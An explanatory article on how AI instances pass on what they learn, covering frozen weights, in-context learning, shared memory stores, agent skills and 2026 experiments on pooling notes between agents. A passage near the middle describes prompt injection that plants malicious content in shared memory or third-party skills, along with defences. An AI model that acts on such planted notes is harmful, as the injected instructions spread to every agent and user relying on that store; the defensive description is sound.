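# How knowledge passes between AI instances

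## What a deployed AI model learns, and why other copies do not learn it too

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Because the file is easy to copy, a company can run the same model on thousands of machines at once. Each running copy, or instance, has the same weights but works on its own conversation or task. Sooner or later, one instance finds information that the others lack. That information may reach them through a written note, a shared database, a new round of training or some other route, or it may never reach them.

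### Training and use

A model's weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program runs text through the network, compares the output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer to its target. Developers do this first on a huge body of text (pretraining). They then continue with smaller, more selective material, using fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of data) and reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely). They save the result as a checkpoint, test it and release it.

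From then on, the computers that serve the model read the weights but don't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of a user telling the model in a chat that it did a good job, which leaves the weights unchanged. The provider makes new versions centrally, every few weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), rather than after each user's interaction.

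Developers keep a deployed model's weights fixed for practical reasons, not because the mathematics of neural networks requires it. The best-known reason is catastrophic forgetting. Training a network on something new can erase abilities it had before, because the same weights store both old and new knowledge. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that this can also damage a model's reasoning and safety behaviour, not just its accuracy on particular tasks.

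Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, fed a small model of 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. Ordinary training of all the weights cut its score on a separate set of questions by 89%. LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, cut the score by 71%. (Their own remedy, one of several, brought the loss down to 11%.)

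Developers' actual training runs appear to cause much less forgetting than that. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with their own earlier checkpoints on 12 public benchmarks. They counted every question that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. The difference is probably due to the data. Developers train on large, varied datasets, while Lin and colleagues simulated a model that learns each fact as it encounters it. A deployed model that learned from its daily work would be much closer to that simulation. It is unclear whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues mostly found that they do, but Transformer reports some evidence that they may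 forget more.

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience during use without losing what one already knew. People have this ability to a fair degree, but deployed language models mostly don't.

Even a developer who had solved forgetting would have a reason not to change a deployed model's weights. Once a model has been in use for a while, there are benchmark reports, red-teaming results (from testers trying to make the model misbehave), customers' integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off that all apply to that exact file. If the weights change, somebody has to redo all of them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that this loss of certification, not computing time, is what limits continual learning in deployment. They have some stake in the problem being serious, because they are promoting a method to get around it, but others make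 the same point. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that safety tests done before release may not be valid for a model that keeps learning afterwards.

Updating the weights after every piece of user feedback could also let hostile users train the model to be racist, and well-meaning users could gradually undo its original training. Serving a model is cheap partly because one set of weights handles many customers' requests together, which would be much harder with a separate set for each customer.

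So fixed weights are an engineering choice, and some researchers are working on models whose weights change during deployment. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates an agent's weights while it is in use, behind an ordinary chat interface. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights, switched off all training tools and let it edit the numbers by reasoning about its mistakes. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In the eight sessions behind that result, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) cautions that every session started from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate, and that the evidence covers only one family of models.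 The newspaper also found no independent replication. Fan and colleagues describe the normal language model as one that developers train once and then freeze.

### Learning inside the context window

A model with fixed weights can still learn during a session, because new information in its context window changes its output. The window holds everything the model takes into account when it produces the next word: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the output of programs it has run.

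Brown, Mann and colleagues called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and tested it in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task before a question. On many tasks GPT-3 did better with the examples than without them, though its weights had not changed. It could also use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Several models now have windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer.

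A model with a bigger context window does not necessarily learn well from what is in it. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or collect 500 bodies of material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country, and set 1,899 tasks on them. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% on harder kinds of task, such as working out a law from a mass of experimental data. A large share of the failures came from models ignoring the material they were given. Stronger models have come out since, so these percentages are dated, but the control run is more lasting evidence. Without the material, the success rate was under 1%, so the models had learned almost everything they got right by reading the material during the task.

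What a deployed model learns during a session is lost when the session ends, because it exists only as text in the context window. The computer produces each token by applying fixed weights to that text, so an earlier finding affects the output only while it is still in the window. When the session closes, the text is removed and the weights are unchanged. Other instances have their own windows, which never contained the finding. Chat products that seem to remember their users store notes in a separate database and put them back into the window when they are needed.

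### A coding agent and its two discoveries

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, meaning a language model with tools for reading files, changing code and running programs. One instance is working on the company's checkout system. After several hours of investigating missing orders, it discovers a fact that fits in one sentence: a payment library drops large requests without sending an error message, so those payments never happen.

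During the same long session, the agent also gets better at telling real test failures from spurious ones. Software projects run automatic tests, and some fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a slow network or two tests interfering with each other. After dozens of failures have appeared in its context window, the agent more often investigates the real ones and reruns the other tests. Nobody could put this skill into one sentence, and the agent may not be able to describe it accurately at any length.

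Then the session ends. The next morning, another instance with the same weights works with the same payment library for another customer. It has neither the fact nor the skill that the first instance learned.

### Copying is not sharing

It is tempting to think that copies of one model must know what the others know. They do, up to the moment of release. Copying a model gives every instance an equal start, with everything that training put into the weights and nothing that any instance has found out since. A thousand new copies of the coding agent's model would be a thousand agents that trust the payment library. (An operator can copy the agent's conversation along with the weights, and the new instance then begins with the discovery in its window. But in that case the text has carried the discovery.)

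Sharing a discovery means that what one instance found changes what other existing instances do. A successor model inherits the discovery if its training gives it that knowledge from the start. Either can happen without the other. The agent's colleagues might all read a note about the payment library tomorrow, while next year's model, like this year's, is trained without that knowledge. Or the note might stay private, and the next model might still pick up the fact from a published bug report.

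People easily mistake access to the same documents for sharing what an instance has learned. Suppose every instance can search the payment library's manual. They all have the same information about the library, but none of them learns about the defect, because the manual doesn't mention it.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested the effects of document access and shared lessons separately. Their agents handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each, and all could search the same corpus of roughly 700 policy documents. Agents that had only the documents did no better on later rounds than on the first; in the paper's words, such an agent "starts from zero" when a request comes back. Other agents could also write lessons into a common store after each attempt and search it during the next. When these agents were told only whether they had succeeded, their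 success rate over the four rounds was 1.6 times that of the agents with documents alone. When they were also given the correct solution after a failure, it was 2.6 times.

Those figures are for one model, Mistral Large. On a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5, lessons from corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better with the store that the other had written than with no store. These results should be read with some caution, because the requests in the main experiment were repeats, so an agent could benefit from a lesson about the same case it was handling, and because all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The design still separates the two effects, because any gain over the control had to come from something other than the documents.

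### Channels and how to measure them

A channel is any route by which something one instance has learned can affect what another does. Both a text file and a training run can be channels. Five measures make it possible to compare such different channels.

| Measure | Meaning | In the case of the coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it carries | Facts, skills or both | The payment defect is a fact, judging test failures is a skill |
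| Capacity | How much gets through at a time | One sentence, or the logs of many months |
| Delay | Time from the discovery to its first effect on another instance | Seconds for a note, weeks or months for a new version of the model |
| Loss | What drops out or changes on the way | Someone writes "large requests fail" and leaves out "silently" |
| Reach | Which instances and which later models receive it | This customer's agents, every customer's agents, or the next model |

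A channel can do well by one measure and badly by another. A line in the project's notes can pass on nearly everything about the payment defect immediately, but only to instances that open those notes. It is also hard to see what line could pass on the skill.

### Cumulative culture

Biologists and anthropologists have long studied how discoveries spread and build up in groups. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) reviewed the many definitions in use and identified four core conditions: an individual comes up with a new or changed behaviour, others learn it from that individual, it improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvement builds on improvement. Researchers often compare this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way.

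Meerkat pups that learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs have a tradition, but it does not accumulate because no meerkat improves on it. Homing pigeons come closer to accumulating improvements. In one experiment, an experienced bird flew a route with a naive one, and then the researchers replaced the more experienced bird with another newcomer. After five such generations, the routes were shorter than those of birds that had flown just as often without any replacement.

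Many researchers use "cumulative culture" in a stronger sense, to mean learning that is passed on and improved over generations until it exceeds what any individual could work out alone. For example, no single person could invent everything that a community in the Kalahari knows about finding water and making arrow poison. Both senses require learning to be passed on. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that an innovation is otherwise lost when the innovator dies or the group breaks up. Similarly, what an AI instance learns is lost when its session ends unless it has been passed on.

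AI instances are numerous, fast and identical at the start, and observers draw very different conclusions from that. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has stressed that identical copies can average what they learn, whereas the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". The question is whether thousands of instances, each of which learns something and then ends, can build up knowledge as a human community does, or whether such a population is culturally weaker than one would expect from its size.

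## Written notes and shared memory stores

The simplest way for one instance to pass on a discovery is to write it down where another instance will read it. Once the second instance has the note in its context window, it can use the discovery through in-context learning.

For the payment defect, this takes five steps, and the discovery can be lost at any of them. The coding agent has to notice that it has found something worth passing on, write it down, and store the note somewhere that outlasts the session. As notes pile up, someone has to consolidate them by merging duplicates and removing what is out of date. Then a later instance has to retrieve the right note when it needs it.

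### Noticing and writing

When the agent finds the defect, its context window already holds hours of logs, code and failed attempts, most of which would help nobody else. To write a useful note, it has to judge what a new instance wouldn't know. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post arguing that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, explains why this is hard. The model has to distinguish what it learned during the session from what it knew from training, and then predict how a new instance would respond to the note. If the agent wrongly assumes that every instance knows about the payment library, it writes nothing. If it mistakes knowledge from training for something it learned during the session, it fills the store with things every instance already knows. The post attributes the poor performance of early memory features in chat products mainly to this difficulty.

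A developer can have a model review every task afterwards, rather than rely on the agent to notice lessons while it works. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with the same language model that runs the agent. After each task, the model reads the record of the attempt, judges whether it succeeded and extracts up to three lessons. The model has no answer key, so it often misjudges. On a set of online shopping tasks, it was right 72.7% of the time.

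Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that the agent's success rate was about the same at any accuracy between 70% and 90%, though it was highest with a perfect judge. Perhaps the judge's errors put less bad advice in the store than one would expect, because many of the lessons are sensible whether or not the attempt behind them succeeded.

Each note has a title, a one-sentence summary and a short explanation. The developers tell the model to write lessons that apply across tasks, rather than lessons about one website or request. That is reasonable for general advice about browsing but not for the payment note, where an agent might write "check that large requests arrive" and leave out the name of the library that drops them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a related problem called "brevity bias", in which methods that automatically improve a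 model's instructions tend to produce short, generic ones, even for work that depends on detail. Some of what an agent learns, perhaps including its skill with test failures, may be impossible to put into words.

### Storing: Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells a service called Managed Agents that runs agents for other companies' developers. Each session starts with a fresh context window, but since April 2026 developers have been able to attach memory stores, which are collections of text documents that last from one session to the next.

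Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a memory store appears to the agent as an ordinary directory, which it reads and writes with the same tools it uses for other files. The service adds a short description of each store to the agent's instructions so the agent can find it. Developers can attach stores only when they create a session. Agents can write to a store by default, but developers can make it read-only. A company might give all its agents a read-only store of coding standards and a writable store for the project they are working on.

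If the coding agent saves a file about the payment library in the project's store, other sessions with the same store can read it almost immediately. Sessions on customers' own servers see it after a short lag because each works on a local copy. *Claude Managed Agents Memory Stores*, a developer's notes on the documentation, gives the default interval between synchronisations as 15 seconds. An agent already partway through a task will probably not benefit, though, unless it checks the store again.

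Several agents may try to edit the same note at once. To avoid overwriting another agent's work, a program can send its change with a fingerprint of the text it read. If the note has changed since then, the service rejects the edit, and the program has to read the new version and try again. The service also keeps old versions of each note and a log of which session wrote what, so developers can trace a bad note to its origin.

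A store belongs to one workspace, a division of a customer's account, so an instance working for a different customer can't read the first agent's note about the payment defect. The notes are plain text, so any Claude model with access to the store can read them, including later models.

### How much a store can hold

Anthropic calls each document in a store a memory. The June 2026 version of its *Using agent memory* gave limits of 100 kB, or about 25,000 tokens, per memory and 2,000 memories per store. By October, Anthropic had raised the limit per store to 10,000 memories. *Create a Memory*, a technical reference page from Anthropic, gives the same size limit of 100 kB. A full store could therefore hold 1 GB, or about 250 million tokens.

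| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of one memory | 100 kB (25,000 tokens) | 100 kB (25,000 tokens) |
| Memories per store | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Ceiling per store | 200 MB (50 million tokens) | 1 GB (250 million tokens) |
| Stores per session | 8 | 8 |
| Ceiling per session | 1.6 GB (400 million tokens) | 8 GB (2 billion tokens) |

The actual limit may be lower. *Claude Managed Agents now have Built-in Memory*, by the developer 정상록, lists a launch limit of 100 MB on each store's total size. If that limit still applies, a store can hold about 25 million tokens.

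Either figure is far more than a model can read at once. A context window of a million tokens holds 40 full memories, or 0.4% of a store at the October limits. The agent has to choose what to read, and the memories it doesn't read have no effect on its work.

A busy store would probably reach its limit on the number of memories before it ran out of space. *Prosaic Continual Learning* includes a rough calculation, with invented numbers, in which an agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each. If half of a million-token context window is free for notes, it fills up in 50 days. If the agent instead saved each task's notes as a separate memory in a store, it would take 1,000 days to reach the limit of 10,000 memories. A thousand agents sharing the store would reach that limit in one day, with only 10 million tokens stored.

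When a store is full, agents can still read and edit existing memories but can't add new ones. So an agent might notice a defect and write it up well, but the discovery would be lost when the session ends. Anthropic recommends separate stores for separate users, projects and subjects, which delays this problem but also means that each note reaches fewer agents.

### Consolidating

Agents write their notes one at a time, usually without checking everything already in the store. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a store builds up duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. Anthropic addresses this with a separate job called dreaming, in which Claude reads an existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. Claude then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new observations added. The job usually takes from a few minutes to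 a few hours. It never changes the original store, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one if they prefer the original.

A dream reads the transcripts as well as the notes, so it can catch things the agents missed. Suppose a dozen agents each lost an hour to the payment defect, and each treated it as a one-off network problem. None of them would have written a note, but a model reading all twelve transcripts could see the pattern. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported the launch on 6 May in *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), although Anthropic's own announcement is now dated 19 May.

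That product announcement, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), includes a result from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. With dreaming, its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold "in their tests". The figure is Harvey's own and unaudited, and the announcement gives neither the rates before and after nor a description of the tasks. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the agents must have been finishing at most about one task in six beforehand, and a sixfold gain isn't possible on tasks that agents already do fairly well. Harvey's agents may have been failing repeatedly for the same few reasons. The announcement mentions workarounds for problems with file types and particular tools, which one good note can fix.

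Consolidation can also destroy information. *Agentic Context Engineering* reports a case study on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. After each step, a language model rewrote all the accumulated notes. Once the notes had grown long, the model tended to replace them with a much shorter and less informative summary, and performance fell sharply. The paper calls this "context collapse". A model that rewrites a long document in full has to reproduce every detail worth keeping, because the next rewrite starts from the new text.

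Dreaming could run into the same problem if a developer kept using the output of one dream as the input to the next. Keeping the old store helps only if someone compares the two versions, and a person comparing thousands of notes is unlikely to spot one missing qualification. ReasoningBank avoids the problem by only adding notes, never rewriting or removing old ones, but this leaves duplicates and contradictions in the store.

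### Retrieving

In Managed Agents, the agent finds notes by looking through directories and opening files, so it will probably find a note in a file called "payment-library-large-requests" but probably miss the same note at the bottom of "misc-notes".

ReasoningBank retrieves notes automatically. A program converts each task's description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new task arrives, the program finds the most similar earlier task and adds its notes to the agent's instructions. By default, it takes notes from only one earlier task. At each step, the agent must state whether it will use each note.

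However, how similar two tasks are doesn't always show whether they need the same facts. One agent might investigate missing orders while another adds support for bulk purchases. Their task descriptions have little in common, but both agents need to know that the payment library drops large requests.

Loading more notes into the context window is only a partial solution. *GenericAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from experience, points to evidence that models have more trouble using information in the middle of a long text than at the beginning or end, and that irrelevant material competes for their attention. Models also sometimes use notes where they don't apply. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note at the start of its context, while Claude ignored it. This is one user's experience, but it illustrates why a store of accurate notes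 can still make an agent perform worse.

### Whether distilled lessons help

Ouyang and colleagues tested the whole process on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The store started empty, and the tasks arrived one after another. The lessons raised the overall success rate for all three models they tried.

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
| --- | --- | --- |
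| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

The agents also needed fewer steps. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the gains were smaller, at 4.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models stronger than these two from 2025 might gain less because they make fewer avoidable mistakes, or more because they write and use notes better.

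The study also provides evidence about what notes should contain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a rival method that stored records of earlier attempts scored 42.1% on WebArena, and another that stored successful routines scored 44.1%. A record of an attempt contains more information than three short lessons, but an agent has to find the useful part each time it reads the record.

Recording lessons from failures also helped. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without notes, 46.5% with lessons from successful attempts, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

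Another of their experiments is closer to many copies pooling what they learn. The agent made five attempts at each shopping task, and the model compared them before writing its lessons. The success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. Comparing attempts probably makes it easier to see which decision made the difference, since the task is the same each time.

There is also limited evidence that notes build on earlier notes. In a case study, Ouyang and colleagues followed one strategy for finding a user's information on a website. The advice in early notes was to find the right navigation links. Later notes added checks, and the advice in the last was to compare the results with what the task required. This resembles the ratchet effect in cumulative culture, but it is a single hand-picked example, and nobody showed that an agent couldn't have worked out the final strategy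 alone.

### Notes that a computer can run

A note can also be a program. An early example is *Voyager* (2023), a language-model agent that played the video game Minecraft and stored what it learned as code. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes the system, one part chose the next task, another wrote a program to carry it out, and a critic checked the result. If the program failed, the agent tried again with the critic's feedback. If it worked, it went into a skill library, where the agent could find it later and use it in larger programs. The agent could take its library into a new Minecraft world and use it to solve unfamiliar tasks.

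Code conveys a procedure more reliably than prose does, because a computer runs a program the same way every time, while a reader may misunderstand a paragraph about crafting a pickaxe in a game. The agent can also test a program before storing it. But code only suits procedures that somebody can spell out exactly, and it may stop working when the game or its programming interface changes.

Since 2025, Anthropic has offered a more general format, Agent Skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, with scripts if the task needs them. The agent starts with only the name and a short description of each skill, and opens the rest when a task calls for it. That keeps most of the text out of the context window, so an agent can have many skills available. People write many of these skills by hand, so human experts can use them to teach agents, just as agents can use them to teach one another.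 According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, agents at Netflix now use memory to carry corrections from one session to the next. Previously, staff had to update prompts and skills manually.

The coding agent could apply this approach to the payment defect by saving, along with a sentence about it, a short test that sends a large request and checks whether the payment goes through. If the library's makers fix the defect, the next agent to run the test will find out, but an agent that reads only the sentence will still be warned about a problem that no longer exists.

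### Stale and false notes

Stale notes are hard to recognise because they were once true. For example, a note might describe splitting large payments into small ones to avoid a bug in a software library. Agents may keep doing this long after the bug is fixed, because the workaround still works and they have no reason to question it. Recording the date and the library version in the note would help if the reader checks them.

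When two notes contradict each other, dreaming keeps the latest value. This works well for things that change, such as an address or a company policy, but less well for discoveries. A hasty agent may have written the newer note after misreading an error message, and a careful one the older note after hours of testing. If a note includes the evidence for its claim, the next reader can at least check that evidence.

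Someone may also plant a false note deliberately. In a prompt injection attack, a web page or document contains text designed to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions. Anthropic warned in its June documentation that a successful attack could write malicious content into a store, which later sessions would read as trusted memory. The effect on the agent's context would otherwise end with the session, but a stored note can spread it to every agent that reads the note. Skills carry a similar risk, since companies install ones that strangers have written. In August 2026, Anthropic began offering enterprise customers an automatic scan of third-party skills for malicious content.

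The simplest protection is to make a store read-only for any agent that handles material from outside. But those agents then can't contribute their own discoveries, and they may encounter the most new information. A company can instead have a person or another model review each note before others see it, though this loses some of the speed that makes notes attractive.

Developers who notice a false note in time can restore an earlier version. Anthropic keeps old versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. But restoring a note does not correct other notes that agents have since based on the false version.

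## Tests of sharing notes between agents and users

Ouyang and colleagues' agents did better with notes from their own earlier tasks than with none. This result doesn't show whether one instance benefits from another's findings. To test that, researchers compare an agent that has only its own notes with one that also has other agents' notes, using the same model and tasks for both. Several teams ran such comparisons in 2026, mostly with a few dozen agents or fewer.

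### Sharing procedures but not preferences

The payment defect affects every customer in the same way, but much of what an agent learns at work is true of only one user. For example, one employee may want all function names to end in a certain suffix, but another employee's agent should not copy that preference. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that keeps the two kinds of knowledge separate.

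In ShareMem, each user has an agent with two private collections, one of the user's preferences and one of procedures that have worked. When a language model changes a user's procedures after a task, it also considers whether to update a store that all users share. It is instructed to replace personal details with blanks, so a shared note might tell an agent to look up the user's preferred drink temperature without giving the temperature. For each new task, a program gives the agent up to five of the most relevant procedures from the private and shared collections combined. An agent without sharing has the same limit, so a sharing agent doesn't do better just because it reads more notes.

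Hu and colleagues tested this with four models on three benchmarks. In Mind2Web, the agent must choose the right element and action at each step on recorded web pages. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 simulated users with different tastes. MemoryCode tests whether an agent's code follows the rules that its user gave, and sometimes changed, in earlier sessions. The table shows scores with only the user's own memory, then with shared procedures added.

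| Model | Mind2Web, steps correct (%) | VitaBench 2.0, average success (%) | MemoryCode, score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.06 → 47.16 | 26.93 → 29.10 | 66.41 → 69.32 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.17 → 47.96 | 22.57 → 25.03 | 78.37 → 78.53 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.67 → 43.13 | 18.33 → 19.67 | 56.24 → 57.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.29 → 47.64 | 21.88 → 23.13 | 68.07 → 69.01 |

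Sharing raised all twelve scores modestly, by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points on Mind2Web, 1.25 to 2.46 on VitaBench and 0.16 to 2.91 on MemoryCode. On VitaBench, giving an agent its own user's preferences helped far more than sharing did, raising average success by 12 to 20 points over having no memory.

In another version, agents could also see other users' preferences, with labels showing whose they were and instructions not to copy them. Every model had a lower average score with this version than with ShareMem on both benchmarks that involve preferences. Gemma's MemoryCode score fell from 57.63 to 50.05, which is worse than with no sharing. Other users' preferences filled up to three of the ten places in each search result, and agents sometimes acted on them despite the instructions. In one case, a user liked extra ice in a certain milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot because another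 user had. An audit by a language model found such mix-ups in about 3% of the failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, and in 11% for Gemma on MemoryCode. The mix-ups probably don't fully explain the lower scores.

### Sharing helps most when an agent's own notes run out

The Mind2Web result partly reflects how Hu and colleagues split the data. They gave all the training examples for a website to one simulated user and all the test tasks on that site to another. An agent booking a flight on an airline's site would therefore have its own notes only about other sites, while the shared store would have notes from the user who had been there. This split gives sharing about as large an advantage as it could have.

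They then divided the same examples in other ways, using Qwen. When agents had their own notes on the same website for half of their test tasks, the gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. When they had such notes for 99% of the tasks, sharing made them 0.13 points worse.

How much agents gain from sharing notes depends on how much their experiences differ, not just on how many agents there are. A note about the payment defect could save a customer's agents hours if they have never encountered it, but it wouldn't help agents that already have their own note. A thousand instances doing nearly the same work would mostly write notes that the others don't need.

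ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, provides similar evidence. In *MemCo*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four agents collect experience in different settings and pooled the lessons that seemed to apply generally. In unfamiliar room layouts, the agents succeeded 89.64% of the time with only their own notes, 97.14% with only the pooled lessons and 97.86% with both. In familiar layouts, adding their own notes to the pooled lessons raised success from 96.10% to 97.40%. An agent's own notes record where things are, which helps little in a new layout, while a lesson such as "clean the cloth before putting it away" still applies.

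Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test in *XferAgent* using GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Three agents each collected notes on questions of one difficulty level, then answered 301 new ones using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Notes available | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 48.17% |
| The agent's own | 46.84% |
| Other agents' | 50.83% |
| Both | 52.16% |

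Removing the other agents' notes lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, while removing the agent's own notes lowered it by only 1.3. This suggests that the other agents' notes contributed more, although Li and colleagues write the opposite. Neither difference is very reliable. The scores with no notes and with both kinds differ by only 12 questions. In a side experiment on 45 questions, accuracy changed by up to 11 points when the researchers varied two settings that turned out not to affect which notes the agent received. Chance will matter less with 301 questions, but it could still account for a few points.

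### Whose experience the notes record

In the main Mind2Web experiment, the notes came from human demonstrations, so they recorded correct procedures. When Hu and colleagues instead built the notes from agents' own attempts at the same training tasks, including their mistakes, Qwen's advantage from sharing fell from 4.68 points to 0.31. A bad note does more damage when it is about the website the agent is using, because the agent has more reason to follow it.

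Filtering out bad attempts helps. In a further experiment, the stores started empty and accepted only attempts in which at least 90% of the steps were right. Agents then got 38.97% of steps right with sharing and 36.22% without. Both scores were far below those with human demonstrations, and the filter needs an answer key, which is seldom available in real work. VitaBench is better evidence that agents can learn from one another, because its notes came from the agents' own fully successful attempts. Its gains of one to two and a half points are therefore more realistic.

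Agents that rarely succeed have little to teach one another. In *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Mistral-7b, a small and now old model, sent records of their work to a stronger model, which turned them into advice for all the agents. On three of five kinds of task, they made less progress than agents working alone. The average share of subgoals they completed still rose, from 12.35% to 15.99%, but only because of a large gain on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with just ten test cases. When a GPT-4-turbo agent also contributed its records, the weak agents did better than they had alone on two of the three kinds of task where sharing had hurt them.

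### Notes from a different model

Notes from a stronger model aren't always better, though. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models notes on solving maths and programming problems. The notes came either from the small models' own attempts or from those of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.2% without notes, 60.0% with its own and 50.6% with the larger model's. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

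| Model | No notes | Own notes | Larger model's notes | Contrast between own attempts | Contrast between models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 59.8% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7% | 45.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 53.9% |

Chang and colleagues' explanation is that a model's notes mix knowledge of the task with the model's own habits, such as a preferred way of setting up a problem. A simpler possibility is that the borrowed notes recommended methods the small models couldn't carry out, since all of those notes in this comparison came from a larger model.

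Their remedy is to write notes from the difference between two models' attempts at the same problem:

1. Both models try the problem, and a program checks their answers.
2. The stronger model's attempt serves as the good example, unless it failed and the other succeeded.
3. A language model compares the two attempts and writes down what the good one did right and what the other did wrong. In one probability problem, the weaker attempt treated events as independent when they weren't, so the note was about checking for dependence.
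4. The system labels each note with the type of problem and the two models. An agent later receives only notes on the same type of problem from comparisons that involved its own model.

With these notes, Qwen2.5-7B reached 67.0% on MATH500, and the larger model improved too, from 63.8% to 73.8%. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, the newer GPT-5-mini completed 47.7% of tasks without notes and 63.3% with them.

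Some of this gain doesn't require two models. Qwen2.5-7B got most of its average gain from notes that contrasted two of its own attempts, although Llama-3-8B did not. Chang and colleagues also swapped the good and bad examples. On a set of simple programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.9% without notes, 57.6% with the proper notes and 52.9% with the swapped ones. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the notes correctly identifying the better attempt.

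Notes sometimes transfer well between models. In Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment, two models benefited from each other's lessons. Those lessons covered how to handle a bank's requests, while Chang and colleagues' notes covered how to reason. Advice on how to approach a problem may suit some models and not others, but a fact like the payment defect is true whichever model reads it. Running copies of the same model avoids the mismatch, but it could return when a company upgrades to a new model and keeps the old notes.

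### Choosing which notes to trust

Lessons in a shared store may come from agents that were lucky or mistaken, so MemCo counts the episodes that supported each lesson and those that contradicted it. It uses these counts to calculate a cautious estimate of how often the lesson holds (the lower end of a confidence interval) and shares the lesson only if the estimate is at least 0.35.

If all *n* episodes support a lesson, the estimate is *n*/(*n* + 2.71). A lesson needs two successes to pass, since one gives only 0.27 and two give 0.43. If one episode contradicts the lesson, it needs three. Compared with using the raw success rate, this rule cut the shared store from 736 lessons to 426 and raised success on ALFWorld by 1.4 to 2.3 points. But the successes may all come from one agent, so a lesson can pass without any other agent confirming it. The rule would also hold back the payment note until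 some agent had hit the defect a second time.

Selecting notes to suit the task made a much bigger difference. When Liao and colleagues always gave agents five of their own notes and five shared ones, success in unfamiliar layouts was 16 percentage points lower than with MemCo's selection. That puts it at about 82%, below the 89.64% for agents using only their own notes. The same shared notes could therefore help or harm, depending on how the system chose and presented them.

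Agent KB, introduced by Tang and colleagues in 2025, pools experience from agents built with different software. In tests by Li and colleagues, an adapted version raised success on ALFWorld from 84.7% to 88.3%, made no difference on a set of programming problems and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score on GAIA from 48.17% to 46.51%. Luna also scored lower with each of the four other rival memory systems they tried than with no notes. Developers of a new system have less reason to tune its rivals carefully, so these results are weak evidence against any one of them. They do suggest that irrelevant notes may harm a strong model's performance more than a weak one's.

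### Many agents, many generations

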